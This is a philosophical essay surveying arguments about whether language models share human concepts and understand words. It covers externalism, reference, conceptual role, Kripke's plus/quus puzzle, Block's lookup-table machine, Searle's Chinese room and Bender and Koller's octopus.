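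One objection to social externalism is that it makes concepts too easy to share. Burge described somebody who believes that sofas are religious objects, and social externalists usually say that he has the concept of a sofa. Some philosophers think that a person's conception can be too strange for him to have the concept. A social externalist can reply that deference sets a limit. If the man would give up his theory when a furniture dealer corrected him, he still shares the dealer's concept, but if he would insist on his own use of the word, he might not. To test for deference, an experimenter would have to correct the player and check whether it also changed its use of the word in later cases.

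### Chatbots and plain language models

Chatbots use our words and can take corrections from us, so perhaps they can borrow our concepts too. The philosopher Patrick Butlin argued in 2021 that chatbots can, but that plain language models, which only continue text, cannot. In *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, Søgaard (2025) rejects his conclusion about plain models.

Butlin's distinction depends on what each system is for. A medical chatbot has to recommend suitable treatment, so it needs to track the patient's symptoms, and some of its internal states can therefore be about headaches. A plain language model may write "paracetamol" after "For a headache, take", but its job only requires it to track which words follow which.

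A chatbot with states about headaches could share our concept of a headache in the ways people share concepts with one another. It could change how it uses "headache" when people correct it, take for granted that a patient's word and its own internal symbol refer to the same thing, and use patients' reports to detect headaches, much as a doctor does. Never having had a headache need not prevent this, since a person blind from birth can understand the word "red".

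Developers now usually train language models further before releasing them as chatbots. This training can include example questions and answers on a particular topic, or people's assessments of the model's replies (Grindrod, 2024, *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*). A model trained to give correct medical answers has a function beyond continuing text. Many of today's systems therefore fall on the chatbot side of Butlin's distinction, although he was writing about GPT-3. A model without this further training would still fall on the other side.

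Søgaard objects that the distinction has absurd results. Suppose a company trains a plain model to be a chatbot, but the model is already so good at dialogue that the training changes nothing, so the company ends up with two identical files. According to Søgaard, Butlin must say that the chatbot understands language and the original does not. If people then copied both files across the internet, Butlin would also have to say that some of the copies understand language and others don't.

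A social externalist may not find this absurd. A perfect copy of a banknote isn't money, because it has the wrong history, and Burge's two men have different beliefs although they are physically identical. Butlin could also deny that the second file has a new function, since on his account a use gives a device a function only if that use helped to shape the device. But then whether a model understood anything might depend on a change during training to the hundredth decimal place of one number. Søgaard finds that absurd too, and it does seem implausible.

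Søgaard also argues that plain models meet Butlin's conditions for borrowing. For example, Søgaard claims that they defer to experts, if authors count as experts, because they learn from what authors write. This is less convincing. If a plain model is continuing a message from somebody who thinks he has arthritis in his thigh, it should repeat the mistake, because the writer probably would, whereas a speaker who deferred to doctors would correct it.

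It is also unclear what a plain model is for. Its training rewards it for predicting text, but Søgaard points out that developers also select models for their capabilities. A developer might keep the version that answers medical questions better and delete the other. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (Rhee, 2026) reports a related requirement from the philosophers Coelho Mollo and Millière. They hold that an internal state refers to something only if it carries information about that thing and a history of selection has given it the function of doing so. It would be more useful to ask whether anybody selected a model for being right about headaches than whether it is a chatbot.

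### Do a model's words refer?

Mandelkern and Linzen offer a more direct argument that doesn't depend on functions. In their example, some ants happen to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" in the sand. A student, Luke, texts you the same sentence after reading it in a very short article. Gödel proved this, not Peano, so Luke has said something false about the mathematician Peano, whereas the ants haven't said anything.

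Luke has never met Peano, and the only substantial thing he believes about him is false. His word "Peano" still refers to Peano because he picked it up from an article by people whose use of the name traces back to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen point out that a language model could learn the name from the same article. Its input would be a string of symbols, but those symbols have a history that connects them to Peano. If the model belongs to the same linguistic community as Luke, its word refers to Peano too. They think the model's ordinary way of talking counts in favour of its belonging to that community, though they don't claim to have proved that it does.

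Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, replies that a word's history cannot explain its reference. History does explain why "water" refers to H₂O and not to XYZ, since there was no XYZ around when people on Earth learned the word. But it doesn't explain why "water" refers to H₂O and not to oxygen. Water contains oxygen, so whenever people used the word in front of water, oxygen was there too. To explain why the word refers to one and not the other, we need something true of only one of them.

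Ostertag considers whether deferring to chemists would help. Chemists might use "water" for pure H₂O but never for pure oxygen. But they also use it for drinking water, which is far from pure, and even in the laboratory they may mean different things by it in different experiments. Ordinary speakers would have to defer only to the right uses, and it is hard to see how they could pick these out without some beliefs or abilities of their own.

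This is a good objection to the idea that history is enough, but it applies to people's words as much as to a model's. Whatever people need besides history, a model might have too. One candidate is the inferences that speakers draw. People infer that water is a liquid and that fish live in it, but they don't infer these things about oxygen. Mandelkern and Linzen don't think such inferences can fix reference on their own, but they expect models to be good at them, since models learn connections between words.

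Ostertag also points out that Saul Kripke, whose work inspired much of this tradition, did not think history was enough. Kripke held that a person who picks up a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person they heard it from. Ostertag accepts that nothing in principle prevents models' words from referring if models can have such intentions, or if reference doesn't require them, but he doubts that either condition holds.

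Even if Mandelkern and Linzen are right that a model's words can refer, it doesn't follow that the model shares our concepts. They separate whether a model's words refer from whether the model itself refers to anything. The word "headache" on a photocopied leaflet refers to headaches, but the photocopier has no concept of a headache.

### Meaning as relations between concepts

In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) think the debate gives reference too much importance. You can imagine a postage stamp made of clear glass, one bigger than a house, or one that ants make out of scent. You can't have considered all of these when you learned the word, so you can't have learned a list of the things it refers to. Roughly, something is a stamp because you pay for it and attach it to a letter so that somebody will deliver the letter.

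Piantadosi and Hill hold a conceptual role theory, on which a concept's meaning comes from its relations to other concepts. They compare this to the equation *f* = *ma*, which relates force, mass and acceleration without specifying what any of them ultimately is. They treat reference as one optional part of a concept's role. They argue that we can tell what meanings a model has only from how its internal states relate to one another, not from its training data or design. If this is right, measurements of representational similarity bear directly on whether a model shares our concepts, since those measurements compare such relations.

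No two people have exactly the same relations between their concepts. Suppose you believe that changes in the weather cause headaches and your sister believes that they don't. If every relation counts, you and your sister have different concepts of a headache, so you are talking about different things and don't disagree. You would also get a new concept of a headache every time you learned something about headaches.

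A defender could say that only certain relations matter, such as the one between headaches and pain, but it is hard to say which ones. Payment seems essential to stamps, for example, but a country could give them away. Another reply is that concepts can have similar roles without having identical ones. Piantadosi and Hill suggest something like this when they describe the concept of water as meaningful before people discovered water's chemical composition and richer afterwards. But this reply gives up the idea that sharing a concept is all or nothing.

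A second difficulty is that the same relations can fit different subjects. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, illustrate this with the word "and". A sentence of the form "A and B" is true exactly when both parts are true. A simple circuit has the same pattern if its output is on exactly when both inputs are on, so the pattern alone can't show whether a system is dealing with sentences or electricity.

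A large network of relations should be harder to fit by accident than one small pattern. Søgaard notes that language models arrange words so similarly across languages that researchers can match many words with their translations without a dictionary. He thinks these arrangements also resemble those of images closely enough to support a weak form of reference, in which words correspond to representations of things. This is good evidence that relations learned from text reflect something outside one language. But such relations wouldn't distinguish our word "water" from the one on Twin Earth, which has the same relations to other words but refers to a different liquid.

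### Meaning what you say

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a word has a meaning on a particular occasion only if the speaker has suitable intentions, and that models don't have them. Suppose Sita sees something caught in a window, thinks it is a flying mammal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." It is a cricket bat. Everybody else can see this and assumes she means the cricket bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would still judge her statement false. If so, her word refers to the animal because of what she intended, even though nobody understood it that way.

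They extend this to all words. Any set of sounds or marks could belong to endlessly many possible languages, so something has to connect a speaker to one of them. It is enough that she has a concept of a bat, that this concept corresponds to her word, and that a thought containing it explains why she spoke. She doesn't need to think about linguistic conventions, which a small child couldn't do.

According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, models have nothing like this. One of their reasons is that a model encodes "bat" the same way whether it means the animal or the sports equipment. That is true only of the first step. As Grindrod explains, the model then repeatedly adjusts its representation of each word to reflect the surrounding words. By the later steps, "bat" can have a very different representation in a sentence about caves than in one about cricket.

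Hattiangadi and Schoubye have a stronger argument that doesn't depend on this. They imagine a community that writes exactly the same sentences as English speakers but means very different things by them. A model trained on that community's text would have the same parameters and give the same answers as one trained on English. They argue that nothing in the model's training therefore depends on what the sentences mean.

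An externalist could accept the example and say that the two models' words differ in meaning because their histories do. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would answer that borrowing a meaning requires an intention to borrow it. They quote Kripke's example of someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark. The owner got the name from people who used it for the emperor, but isn't using it to refer to him. Mandelkern and Linzen think any such requirement must be weak, perhaps no more than a general intention to be part of a linguistic community. They see no clear argument that models can't meet it.

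In another reply, Grindrod argues that a model's words can be meaningful even if the model has no mental states that are about anything, because the words belong to a language that already exists. Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that a photocopy of a book keeps the meaning its author gave it, but point out that models also write new sentences, which no earlier author meant. That leaves open whether the individual words keep their meanings in a new sentence, as Grindrod's view suggests.

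If a model's outputs are meaningless, we need to explain why they are so useful. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that readers supply the meaning. If you ask a chatbot whether any mammals can fly and it replies that a bat can, you treat the reply as if a competent speaker had written it, and take "bat" to mean the animal because that makes the reply relevant and true. This is a problem for coordination tests in which people interpret a model's messages, because their interpretation could produce a match that the model did not intend.

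### Close enough to understand each other

Perhaps speakers don't need to have strictly the same concept. If a plumber tells you that your toilet won't stop filling because the ballcock is broken, you may know only that a ballcock is some part of a toilet. That is enough for you to agree to a new one. You and the plumber represent the word's meaning very differently, but the situation gives you most of the information your representation lacks.

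Adults manage with only a partial grasp of many words, including names of trees, birds and tools. They often understand a word they couldn't use correctly themselves. Similarly, a two-year-old may call a cat "dog" but still choose the dog when an adult asks for it. The same speaker could therefore get different results on tests of interpretation and production.

On one view, two speakers share a concept to the extent that their representations overlap, and how much overlap they need depends on what they are doing. A customer may share enough of a plumber's concept of a ballcock to pay for one but not to fit one. A model could then share our concepts well enough for some purposes and not for others, which seems sensible.

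But the similarity of two conceptions doesn't determine whether they are of the same thing. Somebody who knows only that elms and beeches are large trees has almost the same conception of each. Their idea of an elm is much more like their idea of a beech than like a forester's detailed idea of an elm, but their word "elm" still refers to the same trees as the forester's. A defender of the similarity view can reply that similarity explains how people understand each other, and leave reference to another theory. That is probably the best position for the view, but it means that a high similarity score can't settle whether two speakers share content.

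### Plus and quus

Whatever sharing a meaning consists in, there first seems to have to be a fact about what each speaker means. In a 1982 book on Wittgenstein, Kripke asked what that fact could be. Imagine somebody who has done plenty of sums but has never added a number as large as 57. You ask them for 68 + 57, and they answer 125. A sceptic suggests that they have just changed the meaning of "plus". In the past, the sceptic says, they meant a different rule, which Kripke called quus:

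*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y* if *x* and *y* are both less than 57; otherwise, *x* quus *y* = 5.

| | Plus | Quus |
|---|---|---|
| **2 and 3** | 5 | 5 |
| **20 and 30** | 50 | 50 |
| **68 and 57** | 125 | 5 |

If they meant quus all along, they should have answered 5. Their past answers can't show which rule they meant, because both rules fit every one of them. They might reply that they learned to add by counting two piles of marbles together. But they have only ever counted a limited number of marbles, so the sceptic can ask whether by "count" they meant some equally odd procedure.

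Kripke had several objections to the reply that they were disposed to say 125 even before you asked. Some numbers are so long that a person would die before finishing the sum, so nobody is disposed to give the right answer. Some people regularly forget to carry a digit, and we say that they mean addition and make mistakes, not that they mean some other rule. A meaning is also supposed to settle what somebody ought to say, which doesn't follow from what they are disposed to say.

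We can't work out which rule people mean from what they would answer if they had unlimited time and never made a mistake, because we need to know the rule to tell which answers are mistakes. For example, 125 is a mistake if they mean quus.

Kripke's sceptic claims that even if we knew everything about a person's past answers and dispositions, we would find no fact that made it true that they meant addition by "plus". This problem goes further than the one with testing people on haiku, where the examiner knew what a haiku was and needed to find out whether the candidate did.

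The problem arises for people first, so a critic can't use it against models alone. Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right that a model's internal numbers fit endlessly many interpretations, and so does a pattern of brain activity. They explain intentions partly by how a speaker's concepts cause her to speak, but Kripke's sceptic would ask why those causes make it true that she means plus and not quus. To show that people mean something and models don't, a critic has to find something that only people have and that answers the sceptic.

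A function is one candidate, because it sets a standard that a thing can fail to meet, as a heart does when it stops. Evolution and learning may have given people's internal states functions that settle what those states mean. But training might give a model's states functions too, which would bring us back to the argument about chatbots.

Kripke also discussed machines. A calculator with a worn part might give 5 for 68 + 57, and we would call that a fault because we know what its designer intended. We can't appeal to a designer in the same way when a language model uses "headache", because nobody wrote a rule for the word into the model, just as nobody wrote one into a person.

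None of this shows that models mean what we mean. Nearly all people do answer 125, and they extend most of their words to new cases in similar ways. Coordination tests can investigate whether a model does the same, even if no fact about meaning underlies the agreement.

Kripke suggested, attributing the idea to Wittgenstein, that we stop looking for such a fact and ask when we are entitled to say that somebody means plus. Roughly, this is when their answers agree with ours often enough for us to treat them as someone who adds as we do. Rhee similarly argues that because we can't look into other people's minds, we judge what they refer to from how they use words, draw distinctions and accept corrections. But Rhee allows models at most a derivative kind of reference, which depends on human language.

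One might object that Kripke's suggestion confuses how we find out what people mean with what makes it true that they mean it. Fingerprints can be evidence that someone committed a burglary, but the burglary doesn't consist in leaving them. The suggestion avoids this objection only if Kripke is right that there is no further fact about what people mean.

### A perfect match on "headache"

Suppose that in every conversation so far, a model has agreed with people about which complaints count as headaches, what might cause them and when to see a doctor.

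For a social externalist, the behavioural match is evidence that the model has picked up the word from us and uses it as we do. But sharing the concept doesn't consist in matching, because a patient with some odd beliefs about headaches would match less well and still have the concept. A record of the model accepting corrections would be better evidence, but a perfect match provides no such record, since there was nothing to correct. Someone who agrees with Butlin would also want to know what training selected the model to do.

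On a conceptual role theory, the match in behaviour could be part of what it is to share a concept, because moving from "My head is pounding" to "You have a headache" is one of the relations that give the concept its role. But if the relations that matter are between internal states, the match is only evidence of them. A person's concept also has relations that may never come up in conversation, such as the one between feeling a pain and thinking "I have a headache". A model that has never felt pain would lack that relation, so it would share only part of the role.

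Hattiangadi and Schoubye would consider the match irrelevant, since they think they have independent reasons to deny that models have the necessary intentions. For a philosopher who agrees that intentions are necessary but is less sure that models lack them, a long run of sensible answers would be some evidence of intentions. That evidence would be weak if a model without intentions would probably give the same answers.

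If sharing a concept only requires enough overlap for the purpose at hand, and the purpose is to talk about headaches, then a model that talks about them exactly as people do meets most of the requirement. Its representation might still lack what other purposes need, such as telling how much pain a silent patient is in.

Kripke's sceptic would point out that every conversation so far is also compatible with a word that means a headache in anybody born before 2050 and a toothache in anybody born later. The same is true of everything the patients have ever said. If we follow Kripke's suggestion, the match is our main reason for saying that the patients mean headache, rather than a clue to some hidden fact, and we would need a reason not to say the same of the model.

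## Would passing every test show that the model understands?

Suppose a model matched people in every coordination test that anyone gave it, including tests with new items and new partners. People could still disagree about whether it understood, partly because "understand" has several senses.

A chatbot that talks to patients might understand "headache" in several senses. It might reliably use the word well, answer questions about headaches and work out what patients mean. It might produce its answers by the right kind of internal process. It might grasp what the word refers to, a kind of pain that exists outside the conversation. Or it might be conscious of what it is saying, as people usually are when they describe a pain.

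| Sense of "understand" | Do coordination tests bear on it? |
|---|---|
| **Reliable ability** | Directly, because each test is a sample of the ability |
| **Right kind of internal process** | Indirectly, where rival processes would lead to different answers |
| **Grasp of what words are about** | Indirectly, and how much depends on the theory of reference |
| **Conscious grasp** | Not by themselves |

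If understanding means reliable ability, a coordination test samples it directly, much as a driving test samples someone's driving on a few roads. Inferring understanding in any of the other senses from a good score requires further assumptions. Three famous thought experiments are meant to show that those assumptions can fail.

### The lookup-table machine

In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to decide which is which. The philosopher Ned Block thought judges were too easy to fool (*Psychologism and Behaviorism*, 1981). ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychiatrist, looked for words such as "father" and replied with stock questions about them. Its inventor's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

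Block therefore removed the judge and considered defining a system as intelligent if it has the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks. By "intelligent" he meant having thought or reason, not being clever. He then described a machine that meets this definition.

People can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour. A huge team could in principle write down every one in which one side's replies are all sensible, perhaps by working out what a particular person would say, and store them in a machine. When you type a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. When you reply, it finds the conversations that begin with those three lines, and so on. Its replies would always be sensible, but Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster", since the team would have thought of everything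 it says, including any good puns.

Block objected that the machine's processing is too simple, not that it differs from ours. He imagined Martians who trade with us, enjoy our films and write for our journals, but whose minds process information very differently. He thought it would be chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent. He admitted that he could not say exactly what the machine lacked, but argued that he didn't need to, just as you can reject a definition of life that implies paper clips are alive without having a better one.

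One objection is that Block has just redefined "intelligent" by adding a condition about how behaviour is produced. He replied with the example of a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The man looks like a genius until you learn how he does it. So our ordinary concept of intelligence already allows that a performance can mislead us about how intelligent the performer is.

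A new set of tangrams or a new partner would not expose Block's machine, because the team has already considered every possible message. Block argued that a similar machine could handle pictures too, since there are only finitely many pictures at any given level of detail.

No real machine could work like this, though. Block assumed, arbitrarily, that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words. An hour of 100 sentences could then go (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ ways, more than the number of particles in the universe. In a tangram game, twelve figures can appear in 12! orders, or about 479 million, so six rounds allow about 10⁵² sequences, without counting anything the players say. Llama 3 70B has only about 7 × 10¹⁰ adjustable numbers. A model that does well whatever the order therefore cannot have stored a separate response for each game. It has to treat many different games alike, which a pure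 lookup table doesn't do.

Block was attacking a definition, so his machine needed only to be logically possible, not practical. For an actual model, the size of the table rules out the table itself, but not other simple processes. Block suggested that a smaller table combined with tricks like ELIZA's might talk as well as most people do, and the pigeons that judged variety show how far a simple trick can generalise. Success with new items and new partners is therefore good evidence of something richer than a lookup table, but weaker evidence that the process is like a person's.

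### The Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) argued against the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands. His example was a program that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, gets one burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate it, but people infer that he didn't, and the program could give the same answer.

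Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English that tell him which symbols to hand back when he sees certain others. He can follow the rules by looking only at the symbols' shapes. To the people outside, one batch is a story, another is a set of questions about it, and the symbols he hands back are answers. With good enough rules, his answers are as good as a native speaker's, yet he has no idea that the story is about a hamburger. Searle concluded that a computer running the same rules wouldn't understand the story either, because it does nothing that he doesn't do.

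Block objected to one very simple process, whereas Searle thought no program, however complex, could be enough for understanding. One reply was that a program could simulate the firing of every nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle answered that the man in the room could carry out the same simulation by opening and closing valves on a system of water pipes, and neither he nor the pipes would understand Chinese. Block, however, thought some systems that only manipulate symbols could be intelligent. Evidence about a model's internal representations could therefore help to answer Block, but it wouldn't answer Searle if it showed only that the model performs more complicated computations.

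The best-known reply is that the man is only one part of a system that includes the rules and the paper, and that the whole system understands. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

That answer works only if a person must understand whatever any part of them understands. Parts often have properties that the whole lacks, and the two sides disagree about whether understanding can be one of them. Searle also argued that if inputs, outputs and a program in between were enough for understanding, stomachs would understand too, since we can describe digestion as a program. This is a fair challenge, and anyone who says that the system understands Chinese needs to explain why a stomach doesn't understand anything.

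We may also be wrong to trust our intuitions about the room. Block reported a warning from the philosopher William Lycan about a similar example. If you shrank to the size of a molecule and stood inside somebody's brain, you would see other molecules bouncing about and nothing that looked like an experience. Block thought examples in which one person does all the work, such as Searle's room, avoid this problem. But someone who follows rules one at a time might still misjudge what the rules achieve together.

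Another reply was to put the computer in a robot with a camera and arms. Of all the replies, this one comes closest to describing a model that looks at tangrams. Searle answered by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols now come from the camera, but he doesn't know that and sees only more symbols. On this view, a model that takes in pictures understands no more than one that reads descriptions, because pictures also reach it as numbers.

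Coordination tests do little to counter Searle's Chinese room argument, because he assumed from the start that the room's answers were perfect. He still accepted behaviour as some evidence of a mind. He agreed that if a robot behaved just like us and we knew nothing else about it, we would find it irresistible to suppose that it had a mind. He thought we should change our view on learning that a program produced the behaviour. But for people who aren't persuaded by his argument, learning about the program is no reason to change their view.

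### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, aimed their argument at models that learn only from text. They distinguished the form of language, such as marks on a page, from its meaning, which connects form to something outside language. If *E* is the set of expressions and *I* the set of things people may intend to communicate, then meaning is a relation

*M* ⊆ *E* × *I*,

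which is a set of pairs (*e*, *i*) where people can use the expression *e* to convey the intent *i*. To understand *e* is to get from it to *i*. For example, someone who hears "Open the window!" has to work out what the speaker wants done, and to which window. Bender and Koller argued that a system that sees only expressions cannot learn which intents go with them.

In their story, two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages by an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at spotting patterns and learns to predict B's replies. Later it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

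The octopus handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, it replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B often said that in similar conversations. A may accept this, but only because she supplies the meaning herself. When a bear later chases A and she asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus has no idea what she is talking about and would fail the Turing test.

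Searle assumed that the room would pass every test, but Bender and Koller predicted that a system trained only on form would fail a sensitive enough one. They also wrote that the octopus couldn't pick out the thing a word refers to from a set of physical objects, which is roughly what a matcher does in a reference game. Coordination tests can therefore do more to confirm or undermine their argument than the other two.

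But their argument doesn't cover most current chatbots. Bender and Koller accepted that a system could learn some meaning if its training linked text to something else, such as photographs or signs of whether a conversation had succeeded. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) makes the same point about models trained mainly, but not only, to predict text. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, takes the argument to apply to GPT-4, but GPT-4 had also learned from images. GPT-5 can also match descriptions to tangrams with coloured pieces, which the octopus couldn't do.

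Bender and Koller gave the bear problem to GPT-2, a 2019 model that had learned only from text, and it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" That is weak evidence of a permanent limit on such models. Llama 3 70B, which had also learned only from text, could name most objects from their descriptions. Its training text was vastly larger than the small talk of two islanders and presumably included a good deal about bears.

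Bender and Koller anticipated the reply that more text would help. They argued that people constantly think of new things to say, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and responses. But a system that doesn't store every response separately may still respond well to new messages, as we saw with the tangram games. We would have to test whether it could do so well enough, because we can't infer that from the number of possible pairs.

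Text may also contain more information about the world than Bender and Koller supposed. In another of their thought experiments, a model learns from English text and a pile of photographs, with nothing linking the text to the photographs. We then show it a picture and ask how many of the dogs in it are jumping. They thought the model obviously couldn't answer. But *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reports that researchers can map language models' representations of words onto visual models' representations well enough to find the right visual concept. A learner with both text and photographs might find such a mapping too, but only if it can be found without labelled pictures, since labels would supply the connection that Bender and Koller said was missing.

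*The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) accepts that a model trained only on text couldn't recognise a real bear or use real sticks, but argues that it could still, in principle, master language much as a person does. It also points out that an octopus that joins a conversation because it is lonely must already have some idea of what communication is, which makes it an odd stand-in for a language model.

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) describes a stronger octopus that A never detects. Its messages seem sensible even when they are about catapults and bears, but the intuition is still that they mean nothing to the octopus. This version makes no prediction that a better model could refute, but, as with Searle's room, no coordination test could count for or against it.

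### Is understanding just an ability?

Some philosophers think all three thought experiments are wrong about where to look for understanding. Gilbert Ryle argued that when we judge whether somebody acts intelligently, we consider their capacities, skills and habits, not the hidden causes of what they do. He compared mental dispositions to brittleness. When we call a glass brittle, we are saying that it breaks easily, not naming something inside it that makes it break.

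On this view, a person who can use "headache" correctly, explain it, notice when others misuse it and apply it to new cases understands the word, and understanding it requires nothing more. Block quotes Michael Dummett's claim that if a robot behaved in the ways essential to a speaker, we could say it knew the language with as much justification as we say this of a person, whatever was inside it. People often credit Wittgenstein with the related slogan "meaning is use". Bender and Koller objected that "use" here refers to how people use language to communicate in the world, not to the patterns of words in a collection of text. If so, a game in which a model must follow a partner's descriptions is closer to what Wittgenstein had in mind than a test of how well the model predicts text.

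Someone who holds the ability view can accept that understanding doesn't show itself on every occasion. A paralysed person can understand a question without being able to answer it. Likewise, if a developer trained a chatbot to refuse all questions about health, the chatbot would no longer be disposed to talk about headaches, but it might still have the capacity to do so.

The view that understanding is an ability fits how we treat each other. A teacher who has watched a pupil solve many different kinds of fraction problem, explain the steps and correct a friend's mistakes doesn't need to examine the pupil's brain to conclude that the pupil understands fractions. The view also explains why a single match in a coordination test is such weak evidence of understanding, since an ability covers many cases, including ones nobody has tried.

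The strongest reason to answer no is Block's machine, a lookup table that has every conversational ability of an intelligent person and, if he is right, no intelligence. Daniel Dennett responded by amending the definition of intelligence to exclude it. Under his version, sensible replies count as intelligent only if the system produces them without the amount of searching growing explosively, as it does when each extra step multiplies the work by ten.

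Block thought this conceded the argument, since the definition now depends partly on what happens inside. He also objected that some version of his machine might qualify if a system only has to put off the explosion for long enough, while people might not qualify if it has to avoid the explosion altogether, because nobody knows that human minds do. Block then imagined a computer that predicts what you would say by calculating the path of every particle in your body. It needn't face the explosion, but he thought it would only be simulating your thinking. This example is less convincing than the lookup table, because it gives someone who thinks a perfect simulation of a person would think no reason to change their mind. Block himself claimed only that the computer was arguably unintelligent.

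Block seems to be right that abilities alone don't define understanding. Defenders of the ability view can still say that, among machines that could actually exist, any that succeeds at a broad enough range of tasks will have a rich process behind its success. That is plausible, but we only see results from a finite number of tests and have to guess how the model would do on the rest. For that we need to know something about how it works, because a model that relies on a shortcut and one that doesn't may differ only on cases nobody has tried. So even someone who thinks understanding is just an ability has a reason to examine the model's internal workings.

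### Disagreements about facts and about the word

In *Language Models Understand Us, Poorly*, Moore (2022) distinguishes understanding as reliability, which means responding as others expect, from understanding as representation. On the representation view, a listener understands if the words produce an internal representation similar enough to the one the speaker intended, so someone who blurts out the right answer without thinking has not understood the question. Two friends exchanging messages can assume that their minds work in much the same way, but Moore argues that we can't assume this about a chatbot.

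Moore holds that reliability is necessary for understanding and that representation is sufficient. Both can be true only if anything with the right representation is also reliable. The paralysed person seems to be a counterexample, unless "reliable" refers to how somebody would respond if they could. On that reading, it is reasonable to hold that tests can rule out understanding but that passing them isn't always enough to establish it.

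Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, grade how closely two systems match:

| Grade | What has to match |
|---|---|
| **Weak equivalence** | Outputs |
| **Strong equivalence** | Seven features of the process, such as trying and revising, responding to feedback and coping with uncertainty |
| **Hard equivalence** | The step-by-step procedure and the basic operations that carry it out |

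They take the idea from the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, who used "strong" for what they call "hard". They think hard equivalence is too strict a standard, since a brain and a language model are unlikely to use the same procedure and don't need to.

Their example of weak equivalence is Centaur, a language model that other researchers trained on more than ten million human choices from 160 psychology experiments. It predicts people's choices in new tasks better than models designed for those tasks. But it often still matches people's choices when researchers remove the instructions or make them misleading, which suggests that it doesn't rely on the instructions' meaning. We would have the same reason for doubt if a model matched people's "coordinate" answers without the instruction to coordinate.

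A coordination test can establish weak equivalence over the cases it covers. Strong equivalence, as Richardson and colleagues define it, seems a better standard for skilled work than for understanding a word. Somebody who names the Eiffel Tower in two seconds has understood the question without making drafts or abandoning attempts. Richardson and colleagues also propose to measure such features partly from how a system behaves during a task. A big enough lookup table could store false starts and corrections along with the answers, so researchers would still have to find out whether a system was really revising its work.

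The imagined systems differ in both their outputs and what produces them:

| System | Answers as well as a person? | What produces the answers | Verdict of those who described it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Block's machine** | Yes | A search through stored conversations | Not intelligent |
| **Block's Martians** | Yes | Rich processing unlike ours | Intelligent |
| **Searle's room** | Yes | Any program | No understanding |
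| **Bender and Koller's octopus** | Not about catapults or bears | Patterns in overheard messages | No understanding |
| **The octopus that A never finds out** | Yes | Patterns in overheard messages | No meaning of its own |

Some of these disagreements are about facts. Researchers can find out whether a text-only model fails when a new situation calls for knowledge of the world, whether its success depends on a shortcut, and how closely its representations resemble people's. Pointing out that the model "only predicts the next word" doesn't settle these questions because, as Millière and Buckner argue, it redescribes what the model does without explaining how. A lookup table and a system with a detailed grasp of headaches could both predict the next word.

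Other disagreements are about what the word "understand" requires. Suppose everyone agreed that a model coordinates as well as people do, and that its processing is rich but very unlike ours. Block could call it intelligent, as he did the Martians. Moore, who is concerned specifically with human understanding, could deny that it understands as we do. They would agree on the facts about the model and differ only in the standard they set for the word. Similarly, *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that whether models understand depends on whether meaning is only what a word refers to, or also includes what the philosopher Gottlob Frege called its sense, roughly how the word presents what it refers to.

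A choice of words can still have a factual reason. Moore wants to reserve "understand" partly because a system that represents things differently will make mistakes we can't foresee. Researchers could test that by checking whether models with less humanlike representations make stranger errors.

The dispute over Searle's room doesn't fit either description. His critics can agree with him about the program and every answer it gives. But he wasn't just proposing a stricter use of "understand", because he thought there was an obvious difference between how he understands English and how he processes Chinese in the room. He thought brains have physical powers that produce understanding, and that whether other materials could have them too was an empirical question, like whether something without chlorophyll could photosynthesise. We can test for photosynthesis by checking for sugar and oxygen,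 but Searle gave no comparable way to detect understanding in an unfamiliar material without relying on what it does or what program it runs.

### Conscious understanding

Understanding a sentence usually involves a conscious experience, and you may notice the difference when a friend switches to a language you don't know. Many people find the Chinese room persuasive because they imagine being the man inside and not having that experience. But understanding and consciousness may not always occur together. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, people who reject Searle's way of linking them could hold that a program creates understanding without consciousness. Conversely, a robot might be about as conscious as a dog without understanding any language.

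We can't tell from matching outputs alone whether a model is conscious, because we can easily describe the same outputs with and without the experience. An actor can groan convincingly without being in pain, and a stoic in agony can keep quiet. Block pointed out that intelligence is different, since it's hard to see how anyone could pretend perfectly to be intelligent without being intelligent. His lookup table was an attempt to find such a case, but it required an impossibly large machine, whereas we can imagine an ordinary chatbot talking about headaches without feeling anything.

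We have evidence besides behaviour that other people and animals have minds. Searle noted that we readily credit dogs with minds partly because their eyes, noses and skin are much like ours. A chatbot doesn't share our biology, and it learned to talk about pain from people who have felt it, so we would expect it to describe a headache as throbbing behind the eyes whether or not it felt anything. To treat that description as evidence of an experience, we would need a theory of which physical or computational processes produce consciousness, and a reason to think the chatbot has them.
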